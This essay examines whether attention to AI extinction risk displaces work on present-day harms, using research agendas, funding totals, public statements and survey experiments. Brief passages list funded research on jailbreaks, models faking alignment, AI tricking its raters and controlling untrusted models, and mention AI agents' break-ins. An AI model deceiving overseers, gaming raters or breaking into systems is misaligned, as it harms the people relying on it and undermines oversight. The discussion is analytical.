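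The blog omits AISI's trials of emotional reliance, and its two posts on biology almost certainly understate AISI's interest in weapons, because AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret. Moving a few hard-to-classify posts between rows would not change the main findings. AISI writes more about hacking and misbehaving agents than about anything else. It also covers some other present-day harms, but not bias.

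### Two broader agendas

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and many governments support, is evidence against a simple version of the agenda claim. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Alongside weapons and loss of control, it has sections on AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, unreliable systems, jobs, and threats to human autonomy such as dependence on AI companions. Most of these harms already affect people. However, the 2026 edition dropped the 2025 edition's separate section on bias because it narrowed its scope to risks emerging from the most capable systems. A government that relies on the newer edition will therefore learn much less about discrimination than about fake images or chatbot companions.

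The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, also gives more attention to present-day harm than its reputation suggests. Its *AI Safety Index* grades the leading companies in six areas. One of these, "current harms", includes how models perform on safety tests and how well companies protect users' privacy. In the December 2025 edition, the reviewers advised OpenAI to do more to prevent delusions and suicide among its users. The institute is still concerned about extinction, and in July 2025 it gave no company more than a D for its plans to keep far more capable AI under control. But it has built present-day harm into its main tool for putting pressure on companies. A poor grade may embarrass a company, but unlike a capability threshold, it does not commit anyone to delaying a product.

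## Where the money goes

The largest private funder of AI safety expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Ten American foundations have promised $500 million over five years to give workers, pupils, artists and other citizens more say over AI. The yearly ratio is therefore roughly ten to one, though the gap in actual spending is narrower because some of the organisations that share the billion will take two or three years to spend their part.

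A fair test of the claim about money has to compare funding for AI safety and for present-day harms over the same years and from the same kind of source, whether philanthropic, government or company. It also needs a rule for money that serves both purposes, such as a grant for research on jailbreaks, since both swindlers and would-be terrorists can use them. One simple rule is to calculate the totals twice, counting all the mixed money as safety funding the first time and as funding for present-day harms the second.

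### What safety funders pay for

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

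Coefficient Giving gives far more than any other donor. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, gives 2025 totals of $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $30 million for Macroscopic and smaller sums for four others. The total for all these funders and Coefficient Giving is about $508 million using Coefficient Giving's own figure, or about $566 million using Manifund's higher figure for it, which comes from a public grants database. Both totals count some money twice because funders also give through one another, but Coefficient Giving's share is around 70% either way. In a single month, Coefficient Giving committed ten times as much as the Long-Term Future Fund, which backed many small early projects, gave between 2017 and its closure in 2026 (just under $35 million, according to EA Funds).

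The same donor, Open Philanthropy, stands out in conference papers. The team that classified papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences recorded which funders the authors thanked. Open Philanthropy appeared in 120 papers, about 5% of the safety papers whose full text the team checked. The Long-Term Future Fund appeared in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. The search missed some acknowledgements, and a grant that paid for someone's training may never appear in a paper. Even so, Open Philanthropy is very unlikely to have chosen the topics of most published safety research.

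Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical work in 21 areas. The favoured areas included jailbreaks, models that pretend to share their developers' aims, and tests of ways to control untrusted models. Bias, privacy, fraud and child safety were not among the 21. Applicants might have to explain how their project related to AI agents of near-human ability developing goals of their own, and to safety methods that would still work on superintelligence. One of the less favoured areas, AI that tricks its human raters into giving it high scores, is close to sycophancy, so a researcher could probably have won money to study sycophancy by describing it that way.

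Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, explicitly ruled out work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Yet its examples of fundable projects included a database of AI incidents, which would presumably contain many present-day harms. A newer programme for people founding safety organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk, according to Manifund.

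Other safety funders differ only somewhat. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's roughly $34 million at 86%. Most of the fund's grants aim to reduce existential risk, but the priorities of its founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, include liability laws and labelling requirements, which could also help people whom AI is harming now. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor will concentrate on catastrophic risk and leave a small minority of grants for other subjects, such as whether AI systems can have experiences. The claim about money is correct on this point, because someone who wants to study racist loan software would have little chance of a grant from most of these funders.

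### What foundations give to public-interest AI

The main commitment on the other side is Humanity AI, whose ten founders include the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and security. Security includes automated decisions about credit. Some of this money will fund work on harms that critics accuse safety researchers of neglecting, but some will fund other work, such as improving the use of AI in schools.

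The coalition's shared fund has started small. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes $8 million for 12 organisations and $10 million for an open call. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, received $500,000, so Resolution's grant was 320 times as large. Members also make their own grants, such as the $10 million in MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. The ten foundations don't seem to have published a combined total for their spending so far. In November 2023, ten foundations pledged more than $200 million with no timetable, and that pledge may overlap with the new one.

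Some donors support both sides. Packard, another founder of Humanity AI, gave $450,000 over two years for meetings where leading scientists discuss AI risks, according to Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Packard also contributed to a safety research fund of more than $10 million alongside Tallinn, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* records.

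The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to classify. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, keeping models under human control, and AI's effects on young people. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to such work in 2026, but by November it had not published a list of these grants. The foundation has also awarded $50 million to community groups and promised another $50 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). That money supports local charities, some of which use AI, so it funds neither safety work nor research on harm.

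### Two British grant programmes

Government money is easiest to compare in Britain, where the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a programme of each kind. Its Alignment Project chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The funding totalled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One project aims to build an AI system that explains its reasoning and has little tendency to act on its own.

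The other programme aims to make society more resilient. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, for a total of at most £4 million. One studies disinformation during security emergencies, another studies the risk that AI will infer people's locations from their photographs, and others concern health care and the workplace. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* announced a budget of up to £8.5 million for the whole programme.

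Alignment funding is therefore about seven times resilience funding if we count the resilience grants awarded, or three times if we count the full resilience budget. Companies and donors supplied part of the £27 million, so neither ratio measures public money alone. About five of the 20 resilience projects deal with how AI agents behave, and no project title mentions discrimination. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says the institute is unlikely to run a similar alignment programme in 2026, so the gap may not last.

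### The sums for 2026

The published figures do not allow a proper comparison for 2025 because Humanity AI's members only began making grants under the initiative that autumn. A rough comparison is possible for 2026. If the coalition spreads its $500 million evenly, it would spend $100 million that year, while Manifund's estimates for all the safety funders on its list add up to about $1.85 billion, again with some double counting.

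| Method of counting | Safety | Public-interest AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed safety funders against Humanity AI | $1.85bn | $100m | 18.5 to 1 |
| The same, with the OpenAI Foundation's $250m moved to the other side | $1.6bn | $350m | 4.6 to 1 |
| Coefficient Giving alone, with the OpenAI Foundation still on the other side | $1bn | $350m | 2.9 to 1 |

The last row is very generous to safety funders, since it ignores most of them and treats work on engineered pandemics as help for present-day victims. It still compares promises with spending, though. Suppose recipients spend each of Coefficient Giving's commitments evenly over three years. In 2026 they would be spending a third of what it committed in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026:

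(168 + 351 + 1,000) / 3 = about $506 million

That would reduce the ratio to 1.4 to 1. So safety receives more money by every method, but the margin could be modest, enormous or somewhere in between.

These sums leave out money that may matter more than what they include. Humanity AI comprises only ten foundations, and others also fund work on AI and civil rights. Research councils fund university research on fairness and privacy, but there seems to be no overall figure for it. The largest gap is company spending. OpenAI paid its own staff to study how ChatGPT treats users with different names, and Anthropic paid its own staff to study 1.5 million conversations, so neither project would appear in a list of grants. Most of the best work on present-day harm by safety teams came from companies or from AISI. The companies don't appear to publish how much they spend on each kind of harm, so outsiders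 can't tell whether they divide their money as the donors do.

### Filling a gap, or making a field

Safety funders can reply that they pay for what others don't. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about risks from rapid AI progress when the organisation began funding this work over a decade ago. A donor who sees that Ford and MacArthur already support research on discrimination may sensibly spend money elsewhere, even if they consider discrimination important.

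This reply was much stronger in 2015 than it is now. If safety receives several times as much philanthropic money as public-interest AI, its funders can no longer justify their choice by saying that nobody else is funding it. They have to argue that safety still has too little money for the size of the danger, and that depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Berger also writes that Coefficient Giving has tried to ensure that an extra dollar does about as much good in any of its funds. That is sensible, but the comparison doesn't really include bias research, since none of the focus areas that Open Philanthropy listed in 2025 was about AI's present effects on people.

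Critics also object that these funders shape careers and policy as well as filling gaps. Berger's letter contains some evidence for this. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student-run side project that became the training programme MATS. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, whose wife works at MATS, writes that its former fellows now fill a significant share of the safety jobs at several large companies and state-run institutes. MATS also led 48 of the safety papers in the three-conference classification, more than any other organisation on the team's list.

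The governance call also offered money for courses and fellowships, including ones to help government staff understand advanced AI. None of this is sinister, and Coefficient Giving describes it openly. When it invests in AI companies, it gives the shares to a malaria charity by default, to try to avoid having a financial stake in the policies it supports. But a young engineer equally happy to study deception or discrimination will probably find more paid places to study deception. The critics are right that this is influence, and that a large funder helps create the demand for funding that it later meets.

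### Where the money would have gone otherwise

Influence over careers doesn't show that safety donors have taken money from work on present-day harms, and the evidence from Coefficient Giving suggests they haven't. Berger acknowledges "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", but AI safety competes there mainly with global health and farm animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes a commitment from the same main donors for things like vaccines, bed nets and vitamin supplements. If Tuna and Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety, children at risk of malaria would be much more likely to benefit than people wrongly refused a loan by software. A critic may think the couple should support AI ethics as well, but that is different from claiming that AI safety took its funding.

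The critics' organisations do not seem to have lost donors when talk of extinction spread in 2023. Ford gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, raising its yearly support from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its yearly support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, roughly quadrupled between the 2021 and 2023 grants. These are only two recipients of one foundation's money, and Ford may have planned the grants before the extinction debate took off.

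Few safety funders were newcomers who could have moved money from one cause to the other. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders had long been in the field. Most of the growth in 2026 therefore seems to come from established donors giving more.

It is more plausible that safety research takes resources from work on present-day harms when one institution funds both. Packard could have given its $450,000 to a civil rights group, and AISI could have put more staff time and public money into its resilience grants. Neither has said what it would have done otherwise, and Packard's sum is small compared with Humanity AI's budget.

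The question will matter more if the AI boom creates many new philanthropists. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving. Many of these donors will not have settled on a cause, and Longview and Coefficient Giving advise wealthy people on where to give. If that advice leads most of them to fund work on catastrophic risk, groups like DAIR will have a stronger case than they have now that safety work is taking money they might have received.

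## Statements that rank extinction first, and whether they displace attention

Part of the distraction charge rests on what well-known people have said in interviews, and on the belief that such talk draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. This part has little to do with papers or grants. Critics often quote two remarks from the spring of 2023, one by Geoffrey Hinton and one by Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

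### The remarks in context

On 2 May, Jake Tapper interviewed Hinton on television about his resignation from Google. Tapper asked whether Hinton wished he had done more to support whistleblowers like Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out after she raised concerns about AI. According to the CNN (2023) transcript, Hinton replied that their concerns were different from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines outsmarting people and taking over. He also said that it is easier to speak out after leaving a company.

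Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken up during his decade at the company, especially after Gebru's departure in 2020. Silva and Oduro quote a Rolling Stone interview in which Hinton called the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

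Tegmark's remark comes from Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, a round table with Yoshua Bengio and Tawana Petty, then policy director of the Algorithmic Justice League. Petty had just described discrimination in medicine and false arrests caused by face recognition. Tegmark said people might lose control of society within a few years and that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

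Silva and Oduro quote that line as evidence that the field does not consider harms to particular groups catastrophic enough to address, but they leave out what Tegmark said before and after it. Earlier in the same answer, he strongly supported everything Petty had said, and compared choosing between the two kinds of risk to giving up cancer prevention because it distracts from preventing strokes. Right after the line, he asked everyone to work together on all the issues. In context, he was giving a reason to add extinction to the list of concerns, though he put it clumsily to someone who had just been talking about wrongful arrests.

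The statements from 2026 are more alarming but deal less with present-day harm. Jacob Coxon's posts about resigning from Anthropic that September included the line "No other human activity poses this level of danger", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Hinton then told the BBC's Newsnight that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable". Both statements put AI at or near the top of humanity's dangers, but neither compares extinction with bias, fraud or dependence on chatbots. A critic can infer a ranking from them, but Hinton's 2023 answers are much better evidence because he made the comparison himself.

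### Larger, more urgent, or all that matters

Suppose engineers warn a town that its dam may fail within thirty years, while one family there has sewage in its cellar. The dam's failure would be the larger disaster, but the cellar is more urgent because the family needs a plumber today. Calling one problem larger or more urgent doesn't mean that the other doesn't matter, and the council could consistently hire both a plumber and a dam inspector.

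Hinton's phrase "existentially serious" is a claim about scale. Tegmark's point that loss of control could come within a few years is about urgency, and his remark about other issues ceasing to matter describes a world in which everyone is already dead. Neither man says in these statements that discrimination is unimportant now. The closest thing to a demand that one side drop its subject came from the critics. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

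A ranking by scale also doesn't determine who should work on what, which depends on how much good one more researcher or one more hour of a committee's time would do. Hinton told CNN it was not clear to him that anyone could solve the problem of controlling machines more intelligent than people. Someone could accept his ranking and still assign the next investigator to wrongful arrests, because a police force could change its use of face recognition this year.

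Critics have a good answer to this, at least in Hinton's case. Tapper had asked about supporting colleagues who lost their jobs, and Hinton himself brought in the comparison of risks as part of his explanation. Used that way, the comparison becomes a reason for having done less about the smaller problem. This is probably the strongest evidence for the ranking claim, though it concerns one man's conduct at one company.

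### Objections from inside the safety community

Some people in the safety community also disliked Hinton's reply about Gebru. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini were philosophy fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. In The Boston Globe in July 2023, they praised Hinton for resigning to draw attention to future risks, but said of his reply that "rhetoric like this should be avoided". They complained that people too often present future risks as though they "trump" present harms.

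Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly argued that both kinds of harm have the same cause, which is companies' incentive to build and sell AI in ways that serve themselves. They argued that this incentive already leads to surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs, and could lead to something much worse as the technology improves. They also warned that talk of large-scale risk, even if sincere, might amount to free advertising for AI companies unless regulation followed. Both were independent fellows, so their article shows that people at the centre disagreed with Hinton's rhetoric, but not that the centre itself did.

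Bengio similarly said on Democracy Now! that new rules and regulators would help with every kind of AI risk, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and that disinformation could weaken the democracies that would have to deal with an existential threat. When Petty said that the mostly white men now warning about AI had ignored women who did so years earlier, Bengio objected and pointed to his own work on human rights and on a declaration about responsible AI.

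Petty agreed that the two sides should cooperate, but said people in ethics had never been the ones refusing. Google had dismissed Gebru, and other companies had closed their ethics departments. This complaint is about whom powerful people listened to and whom they fired, so a promise to care about both kinds of risk from now on doesn't really answer it.

### The steps in the displacement argument

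To show that statements like these harm anyone, a critic needs an argument with several steps:

1. Legislators, editors, funders and the public hear the warnings about extinction.
2. They have limited attention or effort to give to AI.
3. Extinction and present-day harms compete for it.
4. Present-day harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.

Powerful people have heard the warnings. *Big bang, low bar* reports that in 2023 the subject came up in the White House, in Downing Street and in a president's speech at the European Parliament. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI", where Tegmark was one of the speakers. Bender and Hanna (2026) expressed their dismay at the panel in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. It is less clear that many of these powerful people have heard anyone rank extinction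 above bias, since most of the warnings don't mention bias.

People express a lot of concern about AI when pollsters ask about it, but only about one in 200 names AI or advancing technology as the most important issue in Gallup's polls. That makes it hard to argue that fear of extinction has come to dominate public attention.

Some audiences have less attention to give than others. A front page has a fixed size, and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Blake Richards, an AI researcher critical of the extinction warnings, has argued that a politician leaves a meeting remembering only a few items, and that if one of them is the end of humanity, it displaces something like advice not to use biased models for mortgage decisions. This is plausible for a single meeting, but the warning might instead have displaced a topic like farming or defence, in which case it would have increased the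 time the politician spent on AI.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes a cruder version of the argument, in which companies talk about extinction so that newspapers have less room for stories about plagiarism and water use. He calls this clearly false, arguing that researchers with no ties to the big companies are just as worried and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't show whether they displace coverage of other harms, because an editor might drop a story about water use to make room for a sincere warning.

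Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analysed the argument more carefully in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They divided it into four alleged effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who favour self-regulation, companies steering public debate towards the future, and politicians writing laws about future systems. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether such talk had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

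Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of the argument that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present-day harms. ChatGPT, for instance, explains the boom in AI investment better than fear of AI does. Executives in industries like tobacco and energy have long influenced policy, usually by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about current harms might want developers to clean biased and abusive text out of training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider a waste of effort.

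Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. The analysis also puts the burden of proof on the critics. Pointing out that nobody has demonstrated a causal link is a fair reply to someone who confidently asserts one, but it doesn't show that no link exists.

### What five headlines did to readers' opinions

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the third step directly on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with different participants in each. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

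One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the experiments, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who had read about extinction. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested.

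| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause it. It did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it made them slightly more worried. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

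The one sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). Such adjustments make it harder to declare an effect, which guards against false positives but makes a finding of no effect less reassuring. The larger third experiment is more reassuring, because its published figures imply that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, which leaves little room for serious distraction among Americans. But half the participants in the second experiment were British, and nobody repeated it in Britain.

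A bigger problem with applying these results to politics is that ratings don't force a choice. A participant could rate both kinds of risk ten out of ten, but a legislator with time for one bill has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes and sign a petition, but their test of distraction relies mainly on the ratings.

The comparison with the control group also doesn't test what critics fear most, which is that coverage of extinction replaces coverage of present harms. The control group read no headlines, whereas a newspaper that prints five stories about extinction may be leaving out five about fraud or bias. Its readers might never learn of a wrongful arrest, so they could hardly worry about it. The experiments measured opinions after a few minutes' reading, and no later survey checked whether even the small effects lasted. People who read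 such warnings every week for years might react differently.

Legislators, editors and funders also differ from these participants in that they hear from lobbyists and colleagues, and have to think about votes, readers or trustees. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, safety advocates for years preferred private meetings with policymakers to public campaigns. A survey of the public can't detect the effect of those meetings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the experiments as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

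### Attention and lawmaking after 2023

Swoboda and colleagues relied partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald for evidence about politics and the press. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side than to its critics. Grunewald looked at new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and drew a comparison with environmentalism, to see what happened to present-day concerns after the risk of extinction from AI became news that spring.

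The policy evidence mostly suggests that concern about extinction did not displace attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. The AI Safety Summit in Britain that November was a partial exception. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with current harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies and governments do deal with them.

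Grunewald's search data are harder to interpret. In a statistical model of how interest in existential risk affected searches for fourteen related topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten of them. Searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in existential risk, while searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics" fell slightly. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, all prominent critics, also gained Twitter followers faster around the same time.

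The quarrel may have brought the critics an audience without drawing much attention to the subjects they wanted to discuss. But the effects are small, and most of the "copyright" searches probably had nothing to do with AI. Raw interest in both subjects rose over the period. Grunewald also admits that the model leaves out other influences, and calls each piece of evidence weak on its own.

Prospect reports that in 2026 Bender objected to how journalists were deciding who counted as an expert after Coxon's resignation, which is a different complaint from topics losing coverage. Prospect's writer adds that the press either ignores critics or puts them in a "sceptics box". If that is right, talk of extinction may displace certain speakers even where their subjects still get coverage.

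Swoboda and colleagues also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems that might be just as dangerous. If the two kinds of risk were competing, the outcome favoured present-day harm. But Newsom also said that the bill might burden the state's AI companies, so the veto may reflect the industry's importance to California more than his view of which risks were serious.

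Silva and Oduro think the political focus has since moved the other way, and cite 2025 announcements by the governors of California and New York. But a new law on catastrophic risk does not in itself show that a law on discrimination failed to pass. A critic would need to find a bill that legislators dropped, or a hearing they cancelled, because they had turned to extinction risk instead.

The House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords' list of near-term security risks included cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation. The article argues that a focus on immediate harms doesn't capture what AI may do to poorer countries either, so giving priority to present-day harm could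 still leave many people out.

The best evidence for displacement may come from institutions that have narrowed their agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The *International AI Safety Report* and AISI both clearly give bias less attention than they once did, though both have kept other present-day harms in scope. If this is displacement, it affects discrimination much more than present-day harms in general, and AISI's change may owe as much to British ministers' politics as to fear of extinction.

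### Sincere but counterproductive

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, once accepted the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's results came out in April 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong about it and had changed his mind more than a year before. He considered two kinds of distraction, one in individual opinion and one among the groups that lobby governments, and thought neither had happened. He argued that since Biden's executive order, the safety and ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together.

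In October 2026 Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor made a different criticism, calling the extinction warnings sincere but wrong and counterproductive. They agree with the safety community that governments prepare badly for disasters. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009, and governments never carried out most of them. They also think a cyberattack could plausibly cause cascading failures across the internet, and that security experts have paid far too little attention to the risk.

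They object that the media rewards the wrong warnings, as when Coxon's prediction drew far more coverage than that summer's break-ins by AI agents. They attribute this to the low priority most people give to AI. Hacks are in the news every day, and the break-ins had not visibly hurt ordinary people, whereas the prospect of everyone dying frightens even people with no interest in technology.

This shows that extinction gets more coverage than better-documented dangers, but not that it takes coverage from them. The break-ins had attracted little attention before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have been the reason. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that this lack of attention had amazed and frustrated people in the safety community, who were therefore eager to talk once reporters finally called. In this case the researchers had tried to publicise something that had happened, and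 the press and the public were more interested in extinction. A count of stories about AI fraud or wrongful arrests in the weeks before and after the resignation would be a better test.

Narayanan, too, objects more to public warnings than to research. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were studying them. He expects AI's largest effects to take decades, which would leave societies time to adapt.

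The security expert Zack Korman is blunter. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira quotes him as writing: "This focus on AI causing human extinction is going to get people killed." Korman expects early security failures to be bad but survivable, and to give people many chances to learn and to stop dangerous projects. Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom, doubts that anyone will be able to stop them.

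Much of the disagreement about whether the warnings are counterproductive seems to depend on whether the first serious failures will be survivable. If they will be, studying today's break-ins is excellent preparation for worse ones, and a campaign about extinction that pulls people away from that work could lead to deaths. But waiting to learn from failures is reckless if there may be no second chance. Korman's claim about deaths is still a prediction, much like the ones he objects to.

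### Do worries about AI reinforce each other?

The usual reply to the displacement argument is that fear of one AI risk makes people take the others more seriously. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment fits this, since worry about immediate harms increased, but their third experiment did not clearly confirm it. Idaho's lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites both users' deaths and a threat to civilisation, is a more practical example. The larger fear seems to have given lawyers another reason to act on the harm to children. Sanders, who hosted a panel on extinction, is also a leading figure in the wider popular backlash against AI companies.

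The reinforcement may run more strongly in the other direction. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to move them to action. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The centre, which wrote the paper with two partner organisations, wants more regulation of AI and was looking for messages that work. The result is awkward for both sides, because a theme that moves so few people is a poor campaign tool and is also unlikely to draw public sympathy away from present-day harms.

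According to Transformer, many safety advocates long had the opposite worry, that everyday concerns would crowd extinction out of legislation. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained about smaller, modern problems derailing the effort to keep AI from killing everyone. Transformer argues that safety advocates should now welcome those concerns, because people angry about jobs or surveillance may be the only group large enough to get AI regulated at all.

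Members of such an alliance could still disagree. They could all support outside testing of new models, for example, but disagree about whether testers should spend their first week checking for racial bias or for sabotage. Swoboda and colleagues' example of cleaning training data is a similar conflict. Competition is easiest to see when a particular team has a fixed number of hours, and much harder to find in public opinion.
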